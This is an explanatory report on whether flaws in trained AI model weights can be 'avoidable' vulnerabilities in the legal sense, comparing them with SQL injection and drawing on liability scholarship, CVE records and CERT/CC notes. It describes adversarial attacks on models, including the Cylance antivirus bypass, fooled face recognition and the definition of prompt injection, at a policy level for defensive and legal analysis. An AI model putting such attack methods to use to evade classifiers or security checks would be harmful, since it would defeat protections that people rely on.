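# Can model weights have avoidable vulnerabilities, as software code does?

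## What makes a software vulnerability avoidable, and what model weights are

Software liability is developers' legal responsibility for harm caused by flaws in their products. In the United States, developers are rarely liable when the harm is purely financial. Musser explains in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025) that courts mostly bar tort claims (suits for wrongful harm other than breach of contract) over such losses and routinely enforce the disclaimers in vendors' licenses. Reformers want to change that, but nearly all of them would hold developers liable only for flaws they could have prevented.

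The idea of an avoidable vulnerability developed around software code, which people traditionally write line by line. An AI model's behavior comes from its weights, which are numbers set during training rather than written by hand. They determine how the model turns an input into an output. Whether a flaw in the weights can count as avoidable depends on what "avoidable" means for code.

In this report, a flaw is any unwanted behavior of code or a model, whether or not an attacker can use it. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. In Musser's example, odd input that only makes a database show the sender an error message does not harm security, but if similar input can make the database reveal or erase records, the flaw is a vulnerability. Including implicit policies matters for AI. Musser points out that exploiting a vulnerability usually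 means getting around a formal security constraint, whereas a few pieces of tape that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign do not get around one. A definition that required a formal constraint would exclude many of the attacks that people worry about most.

### SQL injection

Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a website looks up customers by name. A carelessly written program pastes whatever the visitor typed into the middle of an SQL command and sends the combined text to the database. Nothing in that text marks which words came from the programmer and which from the visitor, so a visitor who types a command may get the database to run it, an attack called SQL injection.

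In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used flaws of this kind against MOVEit Transfer, Progress's file-transfer product. The security firm Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organizations and almost 95 million affected people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI responded with an alert. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), they blamed such flaws on developers' "inattention to security best practices".

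The agencies assigned blame because the industry had known about the problem for two decades and a complete remedy was free and public. In 2004, the database system MySQL introduced prepared statements, with which a program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. The agencies also wrote that a simple code review would have revealed the flaw. A developer who still ships it has overlooked a problem that other developers learned to prevent long ago.

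SQL injection flaws still occur. In September 2026, Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 36* featured one in Metabase, a data-analysis tool. The flaw had the highest possible severity score, 10.0, and was linked to real breaches. But SQL injection has become rare in websites, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 essay by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). David C credits better defaults and better approaches, which came only after a decade of compromises and data leaks.

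### From "unforgivable" to a score

*Unforgivable Vulnerabilities* (Christey, 2007) introduced the term "unforgivable" for flaws like this. Steve Christey worked at the MITRE Corporation, the US nonprofit behind two public catalogs, CVE for specific vulnerabilities in products and CWE for general types of weakness. After years of seeing the same mistakes in CVE, Christey proposed five criteria. Precedence means that many other developers, including prominent vendors, have made the mistake before. Documentation means that books and articles cover it. The other three are that the flaw is obvious to anyone who thinks about possible attacks, that the attack is simple, and that a tester could find the flaw within five minutes ("found in five"). A vulnerability is unforgivable if it meets the first two criteria and at least two of the other three.

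Christey took a flaw that meets all five criteria as a sign of both ignorance of security and a lack of testing. The paper's thirteen examples include SQL injection through a login field and hard-coded passwords, although Christey conceded that nobody finds a hard-coded password in five minutes.

Under these criteria, blame depends partly on when the developer made the mistake. Format string vulnerabilities, a class of error in how programs handle text templates, were rare in 2001 and well known by 2007. On Christey's account, a developer who made this mistake in 2001 was forgivable, even if a tester could have found it in five minutes, but one who made it in 2007 was not. Christey was also inclined to forgive vulnerabilities of a well-known type if attackers needed complicated input to get past otherwise solid protections. Blame varies between fields as well. By 2007, developers of leading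 web server software had removed most of its obvious flaws, but many internet telephony products still had such flaws.

*A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities* (NCSC, 2025) considers how easily someone could have prevented a flaw, whereas most of the above concerns how easily someone would have found it. The paper starts from MITRE's 2023 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, which MITRE drew from 43,996 CVE records, and reduces the remedies to eleven. It scores each remedy from 1 (easy or inexpensive) to 3 (hard or expensive) on cost, on knowledge (how widely developers know and understand it) and on technical feasibility. A remedy with a total of 7 to 9 is hard, 5 or 6 is medium, and 3 or 4 is easy, and a vulnerability counts as unforgivable if it has an easy remedy.

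Take input validation, which means checking that input has the expected form, such as a number where a number belongs. It costs next to nothing, developers everywhere understand it, and nearly every programming language has tools for it. The score is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so it is easy. Some of the NCSC's other scores show the spread:

| Remedy | Cost | Knowledge | Feasibility | Total | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
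| Input validation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Easy |
| Sandbox (confining a program to a closed-off environment) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Medium |
| Vetted libraries or frameworks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Medium |
| Secure architecture and design | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | Hard |
| Choice of a safer programming language | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | Hard |

The NCSC's worked example is an SQL injection. Its analysts compared the flawed program with the repaired one and identified three changes. They rated using a safer SQL library and removing a risky function as medium difficulty, and adding a form of input validation as easy. One easy fix was enough for them to class the vulnerability as unforgivable, even though they noted that it had been difficult to find. It might well not have counted as unforgivable under Christey's criteria.

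In the NCSC's SQL injection example, the easy remedy is input validation, and a safer SQL library is the medium one. But CISA and the FBI warned against relying on input sanitization, a close relative of input validation, because it is brittle and attackers can frequently bypass it. They wanted developers to use parameterized queries, the technique behind prepared statements. A remedy can therefore be cheap, familiar and available everywhere and still only reduce the problem. This hardly matters for SQL injection, because a complete remedy also exists.

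The scores are also based on building the remedy in from the start. The NCSC warns that cost and feasibility scores "will increase dramatically" for a retrofit, and gives the example of Google's Chrome browser, whose millions of lines of C++ will take a long time to move to a safer language. So developers are judged by the options they had when the project began, which may be years before anyone found the flaw.

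### Dempsey's floor, middle and safe harbor

Christey and the NCSC were addressing engineers. In *Standards for Software Liability*, a 2024 paper for the law and security publication Lawfare, Dempsey tried to turn the same intuition into a rule that a court could apply. In *On Software Liabilities*, Schneier sums up the proposal as dividing flaws into three groups: easy flaws the vendor should have found and fixed, hard-to-find flaws no one could reasonably expect it to find, and everything in between.

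For the easy flaws, Jim Dempsey proposes a floor, a list of features that no product should contain. It would include default passwords, buffer overflows (in which input spills past the memory set aside for it) and path traversal (which lets an outsider reach files beyond the folder meant for them). In the interview *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024), he suggests that CISA draw the list from the CWE catalog, which held 934 types of weakness at the time. CISA would pick the ones concrete enough to serve as a legal standard, perhaps a few dozen or a hundred. A developer whose product had one of them would be liable almost automatically for the resulting harm. Dempsey models this on rules such as the requirement that a lawnmower's blade stop within three seconds.

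Dempsey's floor concerns the product rather than the developer's diligence because existing guidelines for secure development mostly let developers define their own risks and requirements. A firm that understates its risks can follow such a guideline exactly and still ship an insecure product.

Dempsey would also create a safe harbor, protecting developers who followed a set of robust practices from liability for hard-to-detect flaws above the floor. These practices would include automated code analysis and fuzz testing, which means feeding a program random input to see whether it breaks. For flaws between the floor and the safe harbor, courts would decide case by case whether a reasonable developer would have designed the product differently. In every case, Dempsey would require that someone had exploited the flaw and caused harm, to keep people from hunting for flaws to sue over.

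Jeff Williams, who helped create a widely used list of web security risks, did not think the floor would work. Resilient Cyber's *Software*, a newsletter article, quotes his objection that every type of vulnerability has instances ranging from "completely obvious to insanely complex", so a vulnerability's type cannot settle whether someone is to blame for it. Christey had noticed the same range in buffer overflows and path traversal. The objection seems right about many entries in the CWE catalog, but it is weaker where one remedy prevents both the obscure instances and the obvious ones. Default passwords are never very complex, and SQL injection is nearly as easy to prevent, because a developer who uses parameterized queries throughout does not need to foresee each clever input. A floor limited to such weaknesses could survive Williams's objection, though it would cover fewer types than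 Dempsey hoped.

### Defects, negligence and the Hand formula

For the middle, Dempsey borrows from product liability, the part of tort law that covers harm from products. It recognizes three kinds of defect, which FindLaw lists as manufacturing, design and warning defects. If one toaster leaves the factory with a loose wire, it has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its intended design. The maker is liable even without proof of fault, which lawyers call strict liability. If every toaster in the line overheats because of the shape of its casing, and a slightly more expensive casing would have prevented fires, the line has a design defect. If some use of the toaster is dangerous in a way the buyer could not guess, and the maker gave no adequate notice of the danger, the toaster has a warning defect.

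A product has a design defect if every unit carries a danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. An alternative is reasonable if it was feasible at an acceptable cost when the maker sold the product. Dempsey thinks only this kind of defect really applies to software, which makes sense because copies of a program are alike. Copies of a weights file are also identical, so a flaw in one is in all of them. This makes the flaw look like a matter of design, although it is less clear that anybody designed the weights.

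Negligence is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would take in the same position. Musser explains that in a negligence case, the court would examine the developer's process and ask whether the developer made a reasonable effort to catch foreseeable flaws, whereas in a design-defect case it would examine the code and ask whether a better version was available. Reformers disagree about which of the two suits software.

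The best-known way to make "reasonable" precise comes from a US appeals court case of 1947 about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that care is due when its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size:

B < P × L

Suppose a code review costs $20,000, and without it there is a 1 percent chance of a breach that would cost customers $5 million. The expected loss is 0.01 × $5,000,000 = $50,000. That exceeds the cost of the review, so a developer who skips it is negligent. At $80,000, the review would cost more than the loss it prevents. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, and juries do not do the calculation, but an argument about negligence still has to address the same quantities. This example assumes that the review removes the risk completely. If a precaution only lowers the probability of a breach,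 P has to be the size of that reduction.

### How training sets weights

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI models, does a long series of simple calculations. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, into numbers. Each of its many layers multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the output to the next layer. Developers write the code for these calculations. A large model has billions of weights, which start out as random numbers.

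Training replaces the random numbers with useful ones. For a language model the basic exercise is to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The training program shows the network a stretch of text with the continuation held back, and the network produces a probability for every possible next token. A formula called the loss then measures how wrong it was. The usual one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token: about 2.3 if that probability was 10 percent, about 0.7 if it was 50 percent, and zero if it was 100 percent. Next, the program calculates for each weight how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger, and moves the weight a little in the direction that makes the loss smaller:

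new weight = old weight − η × (∂loss/∂weight)

The fraction in brackets is that rate of change, and η (eta) is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program updates all the weights together, then repeats the process with the next batch of text, through what may be trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training work similarly on narrower material, such as example answers that people wrote or ratings of the network's own answers. These rounds turn the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests.

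Developers choose the training data, the loss function, the network's architecture, the later rounds of training and the tests before release, but they do not choose the value of any particular weight.

A programmer can point to the line that causes an SQL injection, replace it, and explain why no input can exploit the new line. A weights file has no comparable line to replace, because a single answer draws on a great many weights and a single weight contributes to answers to unrelated questions. Researchers can sometimes trace a behavior to particular parts of a network. But a developer who wants to remove a behavior usually trains the model further, then has to test it widely because changes that suppress one behavior can disturb others.

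Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material a language model reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. David C doubts that it will ever have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. A database processes instructions and data in different ways, so a remedy can enforce the boundary between them. Inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'", so defenses have to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

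None of this applies to the rest of an AI product. The training program, the website and its database are ordinary software, and a developer who leaves an SQL injection vulnerability in a chatbot's login page is in the same position as any other developer who makes that mistake.

### Why flaws in a model come as rates

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the software that runs it usually picks among the more likely ones partly at random. The same request can therefore get a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth, so testers report the percentage of answers that are harmful. An image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time, but there are far too many possible pictures to try, so testers run a sample and report the percentage it gets wrong.

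A percentage from a sample is an estimate. If a model misbehaves in 50 of 1,000 tests, the true rate is probably between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent. If it misbehaves in none of the 1,000, the tester still cannot rule out a rate of 0.3 percent, which would mean 3,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million daily requests. These figures also assume that the tests resemble real use, which is a poor assumption when somebody is trying to make the model fail. For attacks, researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model misbehave. If that rate is 1 percent, an attacker with 100 independent tries has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

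No code is flawless, so it would be unfair to judge a model's failure rate against flawless code. The NCSC cites a 2019 industry average of about one defect per thousand lines, and lists earlier figures between 0.5 and 0.76. It concludes that defects will always be present, whatever the product or programming language. At that average, a program of a million lines contains about a thousand defects, most of them of no use to an attacker. A model that fails some of the time is also still software. Musser notes that the definition of software doesn't require it to be deterministic, and counts statistical AI models as fully within that definition.

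Still, the two figures measure different things. Defect density counts places in the code that a programmer can find and repair, while a failure rate measures how often a model fails across many attempts. Developers can reduce that rate from 5 percent to 1 percent without locating any particular flaw, and they may be unable to tell whether the remaining failures have one cause or thousands.

### A working test for "avoidable"

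An avoidable vulnerability is one of a known kind that a developer could have prevented or found before release at reasonable cost. Splitting this definition into parts makes it easier to apply to both code and weights. The test below is this report's own and combines Christey's criteria, the NCSC's scores, Dempsey's proposal and the law of defects and negligence. No court uses it, and none of those sources states it in this form.

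1. Developers already knew of this kind of flaw when the product came out.
2. A feasible measure would have reduced it.
3. Reasonable checks before release would have found it.
4. It traces to a choice that the developer made.

Few people would dispute that an ordinary SQL injection passes all four. The more of them a flaw fails, the weaker the case for blaming the developer.

Whether a vulnerability was already known is the easiest criterion to apply to weights, because it depends on what had been published and when, as it did for Christey. The Atlantic Council's *Buying down risk* (2022) makes the same distinction, arguing that firms should be held to account for known risks but not for unknown ones.

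The measure is harder to judge. The test uses "reduced" because "removed" would excuse nearly every model developer in advance, but someone must then decide how much reduction is worth paying for. Suppose an attack succeeds 40 percent of the time and causes $10 million of harm a year, and that the harm is proportional to the success rate. A $2 million measure that cuts the rate to 10 percent saves $7.5 million, so by Hand's reasoning the developer has a duty to take it. Spending another $2 million to cut the rate from 10 percent to 9 saves only $250,000, so the developer has no duty to do that. If attackers are persistent, the harm would fall more slowly than the success rate, and the first measure would save less than $7.5 million.

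Checks raise a similar difficulty, because a tester who runs enough attempts against a model will nearly always find some failure. Finding one therefore shows little by itself. It is stronger evidence of an avoidable vulnerability if ordinary testing would have revealed that kind of failure often enough that the developer should have delayed the release.

Code and weights may differ most in whether a flaw can be traced to a choice. Someone decided to paste a visitor's text into a database command, and could have decided otherwise without making the product worse. A flaw in weights may also come from such a decision, such as taking training data from a source that nobody had vetted. Or it may appear in every model trained by the usual methods, and then the only choices left to examine are whether to build the model and what to use it for. David C thinks what to use it for is a real choice,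 since a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

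## The view that weights can be defective in the way code is

On one view, weights can be defective for the same reason code can. A company releases a product, the product fails where a better version would not have, and somebody gets hurt. A design can be defective even if nobody wrote the faulty part by hand.

### Software, products and weights

Musser defines software as all the code that runs on a computer, including statistical models, and concludes that a tort regime for software would apply to AI developers. Musser describes a bug as an error that arises because the developer failed to consider some unusual case, a description that also fits models fairly well. Musser finds it easy to see the taped stop sign as a bug, but leaves open whether it is a vulnerability.

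This doesn't quite establish that weights can be defective, because Musser is writing about software that uses statistical models, meaning a whole chatbot or driving system. Weights are numbers that the code reads, so someone could accept Musser's definition and still argue that any defect lies in the rest of the product. Musser also expects AI to raise its own problems for such a regime, and sets most of them aside.

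Product liability law offers a more direct argument. A plaintiff who alleges a design defect compares the product with a reasonable alternative design, and the comparison is between whole products. Suppose a model that reads hospital scans misses 4 percent of tumors, but would have missed only 1 percent if its developer had trained it on more varied scans, at little extra cost. An expert can show the difference by running both models on the same test set, without knowing which weights are responsible.

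The plaintiff must still show that the worse design caused this particular injury, and in a civil case that usually means showing it is more likely than not. If the better model catches everything the worse one catches, the share of failures it would have prevented is

(rate − alternative's rate) / rate

This is three quarters with rates of 4 and 1 percent, which favors the plaintiff, but only one quarter with rates of 4 and 3 percent, so the plaintiff would lose on the statistics alone even though the alternative was better. But a case about a model does not have to rest on statistics. If the developer kept the scan and both sets of weights, the expert can run that scan through the better model and see whether it finds the tumor, a test that has no equivalent for a patient who took the wrong drug.

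### Sharkey's case for product liability

Some critics of product liability argue that AI needs an entirely new kind of law because AI systems learn and change after release. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, replies that drugs already present much the same difficulty. A manufacturer must test a drug in three phases of clinical trials before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will approve it, but much about the drug emerges only once doctors prescribe it to a larger and more varied population. Manufacturers are then supposed to report the new evidence to the FDA, and the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason to do so. The FDA also has experience with AI in products, having authorized 692 medical devices that use AI by late 2023. At first it authorized only devices with "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use.

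Because neural networks are opaque, Sharkey proposes asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, the party legal economists call the cheapest cost avoider. A court would decide whether the developer or the user was better placed to prevent the harm, without having to work out where each output came from. The US Supreme Court reasoned this way in a 2019 case about whether companies that sold turbines and pumps had to warn of asbestos parts that were added later. The majority thought the equipment makers were better placed to warn, while the dissent started from the same theory and picked the makers of the parts.

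Sharkey thinks the case shows that courts have an established framework, even if they disagree about how to apply it. But the framework is for deciding who should pay, which is a separate question from whether the weights are defective. A developer might be the cheapest cost avoider because it could have put a filter in front of the model without changing the weights.

Ryan Abbott, a law professor who prefers negligence, raises another objection. He worries that strict liability would discourage useful AI. Sharkey points out that the usual test for a design defect is close to negligence, since it weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. On Sharkey's account, a developer could be liable for passing up even a slight reduction in risk if a reasonable alternative design would have achieved it at scale. This standard suits models well, because a heavily used service repeats even a rare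 error many times a day.

The comparison with drugs is weaker than it seems, though. The responses to new evidence about a drug that Sharkey mentions are new warnings and newly approved uses, which leave the molecule unchanged. So the analogy mostly supports liability for failing to warn. Cases in which a developer found a flaw in a model and fixed it by changing the model would be better evidence that weights can have a design defect.

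### Vulnerability records for trained models

A few such cases are on record. Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognizing its owner's face, sometimes accepted a three-dimensional likeness of the owner. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw in its database as *CVE-2019-8760* (2019) and says Apple fixed it in iOS 13 "by improving Face ID machine learning models". The entry rates the flaw's severity as medium, 6.8 out of 10, and classes it as an authentication problem, a category that could also include a flaw in a password check.

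Microsoft reported something similar in Windows Hello, which signs people in to their computers with methods such as face recognition. MITRE's *CVE-2025-26644* describes the flaw as inadequate handling of "adversarial input perturbations", meaning inputs altered to fool the system. The flaw allowed an attacker to impersonate a user. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-26644* (2025) rates its severity at 5.1, also medium. Microsoft's one-sentence description does not specify whether the patch changed a model or the code around it.

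Microsoft filed this flaw under *CWE-1039*, a type of weakness that MITRE added to its catalog in 2018. This category covers products that use machine learning to recognize complex inputs, such as images or sound, but do not properly detect or handle inputs altered or constructed to mislead them. MITRE now lists chatbots among the affected technologies. It gives too little training data and inadequate testing as causes, and suggests remedies such as adversarial training, which includes altered inputs in the training data. MITRE also describes the weakness as "the result of choices made during optimization", which is close to the fourth part of the test in the previous section.

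But CWE-1039 is far from the kind of entry that Dempsey would want for a legal floor. MITRE classes it as very abstract and tells people to use it only after careful review. It has no more specific entries beneath it, which MITRE suggests may be because the security community has done too little research on classifying such weaknesses. The phrase "does not properly detect or handle" also implies that there is a proper way. That way is well known for SQL injection, but for altered inputs MITRE lists only measures that may help.

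In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) considered what would happen if catalogs treated every trained model this way. They discussed giving CVE identifiers first to training algorithms, which a note on gradient descent from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University might have justified, and then to "model objects", the files that training produces. A model object is a reasonable candidate because it is a component of a software system, has a definite version and may stay in use for years. Their example was an imaginary record, "CVE-tee", based on a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid its wearer from two widely used programs for detecting people in images.

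An identifier for a particular model would allow more specific advice than one for an algorithm. For CVE-tee, Spring and colleagues suggested infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed pattern, or a rule about what people in the area may wear. Infrared cameras would need a model trained on infrared images, but a dress code would not change the weights. The larger problem was that, in 2020, every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defenses. Every machine learning product would therefore come with open CVE records, most of which would probably be rated critical because the usual scoring method assumes a reasonable worst case. Spring and colleagues didn't think this was necessarily bad, since people would at least know to be careful about where they used such models. The records would be close to useless for deciding liability, because every product would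 have them however careful its developers had been.

The real records are more selective, partly because the CVE program's rules require it to treat something as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one. The Face ID and Windows Hello records therefore show that two large vendors described failures of recognition in the same terms as flaws in code. They do not show that either vendor could have prevented the failure with reasonable effort. Both systems also exist to keep impostors out, so an impostor who gets in has almost certainly violated a security policy. It is much less clear what policy someone violates by fooling a model that sorts holiday photographs.

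### The Cylance bypass

A better documented case involves Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber reported that it could get the product to classify most known malware as benign by making simple changes that did not require rewriting the malware. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85 percent of the malicious files tested, while Cylance measured 50 percent in its own tests. CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019) passed the warning on to the public. Both agencies called the flaw a "vulnerability", although it had no CVE identifier.

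The model had learned to rely too heavily on certain details of a file. CERT/CC saw this as a common weakness in machine learning, but noted that Cylance had also made some unusual design choices so that the product could whitelist approved files. Cylance released a patch within three days of hearing about the problem. The patch changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, removed the input features that were easiest to manipulate, and added controls against tampering to the software that reads files.

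The vulnerability may have been avoidable, since it was of a known kind. Researchers had been publishing attacks on machine learning since 2004, and MITRE had added CWE-1039 more than a year before. Malware detection is also an obvious target for such attacks, because people who write malware want to get past it. CERT/CC knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files made deception harder than with images, but that uncertainty was a reason for Cylance to test.

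Cylance also had a feasible measure against at least this attack. It removed the most easily manipulated features in three days under pressure, so it could presumably have done so before release. It is unclear how much this helped. Cylance declared the problem "fully remediated", but CERT/CC thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough room to attack and expected no easy solution. Two figures that would matter in a calculation like Judge Hand's are missing from the CERT/CC note: the attack's success rate against the patched version, and how much, if at all, the patch made the product worse at catching ordinary malware.

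Testing probably should have caught the flaw. CERT/CC advised developers of security products to test their models with public toolkits for generating adversarial examples, and named three. A tester with a method that works half the time has only about a 3 percent chance of failing five times in a row, but finding the method is difficult. Skylight Cyber had to work out from outside which details the model relied on, and a standard toolkit might not have generated the right changes. But Cylance had the model and knew its features, which gave it a considerable advantage.

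The last part of the test is whether the flaw resulted from a choice. The whitelisting design and the decision to keep easily manipulated features both count against Cylance. Cylance could probably have avoided the model's heavy reliance on a few details, but probably not its general susceptibility to manipulation. A court would have to decide which of these to call the vulnerability, and that could be hard because an attacker stopped by the patch might have found another way in.

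### When a failure rate is a defect

A skeptic could accept all of this and still deny that a failure rate is a defect. Code either contains an SQL injection vulnerability or doesn't, whereas every classifier makes some errors. If errors were defects, every classifier would be defective, and the word wouldn't distinguish one classifier from another.

The reply is that something can be defective because it fails more often than a feasible alternative would. Ordinary design defects are often like this. A badly shaped toaster casing is defective because it causes more fires than a better one would, even if most of the toasters never cause any. Similarly, Spring and colleagues suggest that a system's security policy could be a maximum acceptable rate of false positives or false negatives, and that an attacker who pushed the rate above that maximum would violate the policy. They add that security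 analysts may find such policies difficult to reason about.

In 2017 the law professor Mark Geistfeld proposed judging autonomous vehicles in roughly this way. Every vehicle in a fleet runs the same driving software, so a single crash shows little about whether the design is reasonably safe. Geistfeld would judge the design by how the whole fleet performs in tests before it goes on the market. A design that crashed too often could be defective even if nobody could explain any of the crashes, but a vehicle would not be defective merely because a human driver would have avoided one particular crash.

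"Too often" needs a threshold, which depends on the comparison group. Suppose a new vehicle has two crashes per million miles, human drivers have four, and the best competing vehicle has one. The new vehicle crashes too often if the rival sets the threshold, but not if human drivers do. The reasonable alternative design standard suggests using the rival, but the rival may have had ten years of driving data that a newcomer could not buy. If the standard is what this manufacturer could have built, the court needs evidence about a vehicle that does not exist. The same issue arises with Cylance, whose model could be compared with its own patched version, with other companies' models, or with older antivirus methods that do not use machine learning.

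An average failure rate also depends on the mix of inputs tested. Suppose model A fails on 2 percent of ordinary inputs and 40 percent of attacks, while model B fails on 5 percent of ordinary inputs and 10 percent of attacks. If 1 in 100 inputs is an attack, A fails about 2.4 percent of the time overall and B about 5.1 percent. A fails more often than B overall only when attacks make up more than about 9 percent of inputs. Tests of ordinary driving would favor A and would not measure how either model handles stickers on stop signs.

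Courts may be reluctant to treat vulnerability to attack as a defect. Musser notes that they have refused to call products defective because someone used them maliciously, in cases about fertilizer that terrorists made into a bomb and Tylenol capsules that a poisoner tampered with. This is a serious obstacle to a claim about a tricked self-driving car. It seems a weaker obstacle for Face ID or Cylance, because their main job is to resist malicious people, and a product is bad at that job if a feasible alternative does it much better. The plaintiff must still identify such an alternative. If every model that anyone knows how to train fails at about the same rate, the comparison shows no defect, however high the rate is.

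## The view that flaws in weights come with the method

Comparing a model with a better one shows a defect only if somebody could have built the better one. The opposing view is that nobody could have, because all neural networks misbehave under attack. On this view, the flaw comes from the way people train them, and it makes no more sense to blame one developer than another.

### A vulnerability in the algorithm

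In March 2020, CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, VU#425163, about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce the loss. Such notes usually concern a product, but this one named no vendor because CERT/CC considered the flaw "a vulnerability in the algorithm". As developers ordinarily use it, gradient descent produces classifiers that an attacker with some influence over the input can always fool.

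The examples in the note come from very different systems. An attacker can supply an audio clip that speech recognition will transcribe as any text they choose. A person wearing specially made eyeglass frames can pass for someone else in face recognition. On a closed course, stickers on the road made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes. The developers of these systems had little in common except their training method, yet the systems all had the same weakness, which is good evidence that the method is responsible.

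CERT/CC also put the claim formally. Training looks for weights θ that make the expected loss as small as possible:

minimize E[ L( f(θ, x), y ) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, f(θ, x) is the network's answer, and L is the loss. The claim is that, with the weights gradient descent finds, an attacker can construct an input x′ that differs from x by less than some small amount ε but that the network labels differently. One possible reason is that E is an average over ordinary data, where such inputs hardly ever appear, so getting them wrong adds almost nothing to the training loss.

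The attack cannot work on every picture with every ε, though, because a picture that isn't exactly on the border between two labels keeps its label if the change is small enough. Almost any classifier does give different labels to some pair of nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of a border. Neural networks are worrying because changes too small for people to notice can change the labels of so many ordinary inputs. Researchers measure the degree of this weakness with robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter them within a fixed limit. Two networks can both be vulnerable in CERT/CC's sense and have very different robust accuracy.

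### One identifier or many

CERT/CC was unaware of any "specific practical solution". Later in 2020, Spring and colleagues, three of whom had also written the note, considered what this meant under the CVE rules of the time. When a flaw arose from a function or specification that many products shared, each product that implemented it insecurely got its own identifier, unless there was no secure way to implement it, in which case the specification got a single identifier.

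Floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for numbers with fractional parts, belongs to the first group. Its well-known rounding errors have led to vulnerabilities, but there are published rules for handling them safely, so a programmer who gets it wrong has made a mistake in that particular product. Spring and colleagues put gradient descent in the second group because they knew of no secure method for training a model with it. They concluded that, under a literal reading of the rules, gradient descent should have one identifier, however many products used it.

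A single identifier also indicates who has to fix the flaw. For a flaw in a communications protocol, that is the standards body behind it. But no standards body maintains gradient descent, whose basic form for neural networks dates from the late 1980s. The researchers who wrote the papers were the nearest thing to a vendor, and Spring and colleagues thought they fit that role poorly. Using a single identifier therefore takes responsibility away from the model's developer without giving it to anyone else.

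Several people at CERT/CC, including some of the paper's authors, preferred to call the flaw a weakness and give it an entry in CWE. They were bothered by the lack of an owner and noted that some models are much less exposed to attackers than others. Many organizations also require staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE identifier, but the only known fix here was to surround the model with layers of other defenses. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation, and the note had no CVE identifier.

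Their comparison with cryptography makes the argument less convincing as an excuse for developers. MD5, an algorithm that reduces a file to a short fingerprint, has a CVE identifier because attackers can produce two files with the same fingerprint. The flaw is in the algorithm, so careful programming can't remove it. But a developer who relied on MD5 for digital signatures today would have little excuse, because better algorithms are free. A flaw in the method excuses a developer only if no better method was available. Developers of face recognition systems in 2020 had a much better excuse, because there was no comparable replacement for gradient descent. The CVE rule doesn't take into account whether a better method was available.

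### The CVE program since 2025

The people who run the CVE catalog have not settled the matter either. In January 2025, the CVE Program (2025) recorded that its AI working group had surveyed members about when AI flaws should get identifiers, with "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had drafted a playbook on the question, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The playbook focused on prompt injection and bugs in the code that loads model files, and the group stressed that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

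The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, keep the test that Spring and colleagues used. If it is uncertain whether a secure implementation is possible, each vulnerable implementation should get its own identifier. The rules also forbid organizations that assign identifiers from basing that decision solely on the type of technology, such as AI, and direct them to assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available. A flaw in a model should therefore not be left out of the catalog just because it has no fix.

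One rule does support the view that some flaws come with the method. Under it, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it fits a malware classifier that attackers occasionally get past. It fits Cylance's classifier less well, because the bypass worked on at least half of the malicious files tested.

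### Attacks without a break-in

Musser, citing work by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, observes that someone who puts tape on a stop sign to fool a model doesn't get around any formal security constraint. This observation can also support the view that flaws in weights come with the method. If the attacker broke no rule that the model was supposed to enforce, it is hard to see what the developer failed to secure.

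The argument has some support in US law. The main federal anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits "unauthorized access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court directed courts to ask whether the gate to a computer system was up or down, meaning whether the person could access it. Musser infers that putting tape on a stop sign could not be unauthorized access to a car's vision model, because the tape doesn't bypass any gate on the model.

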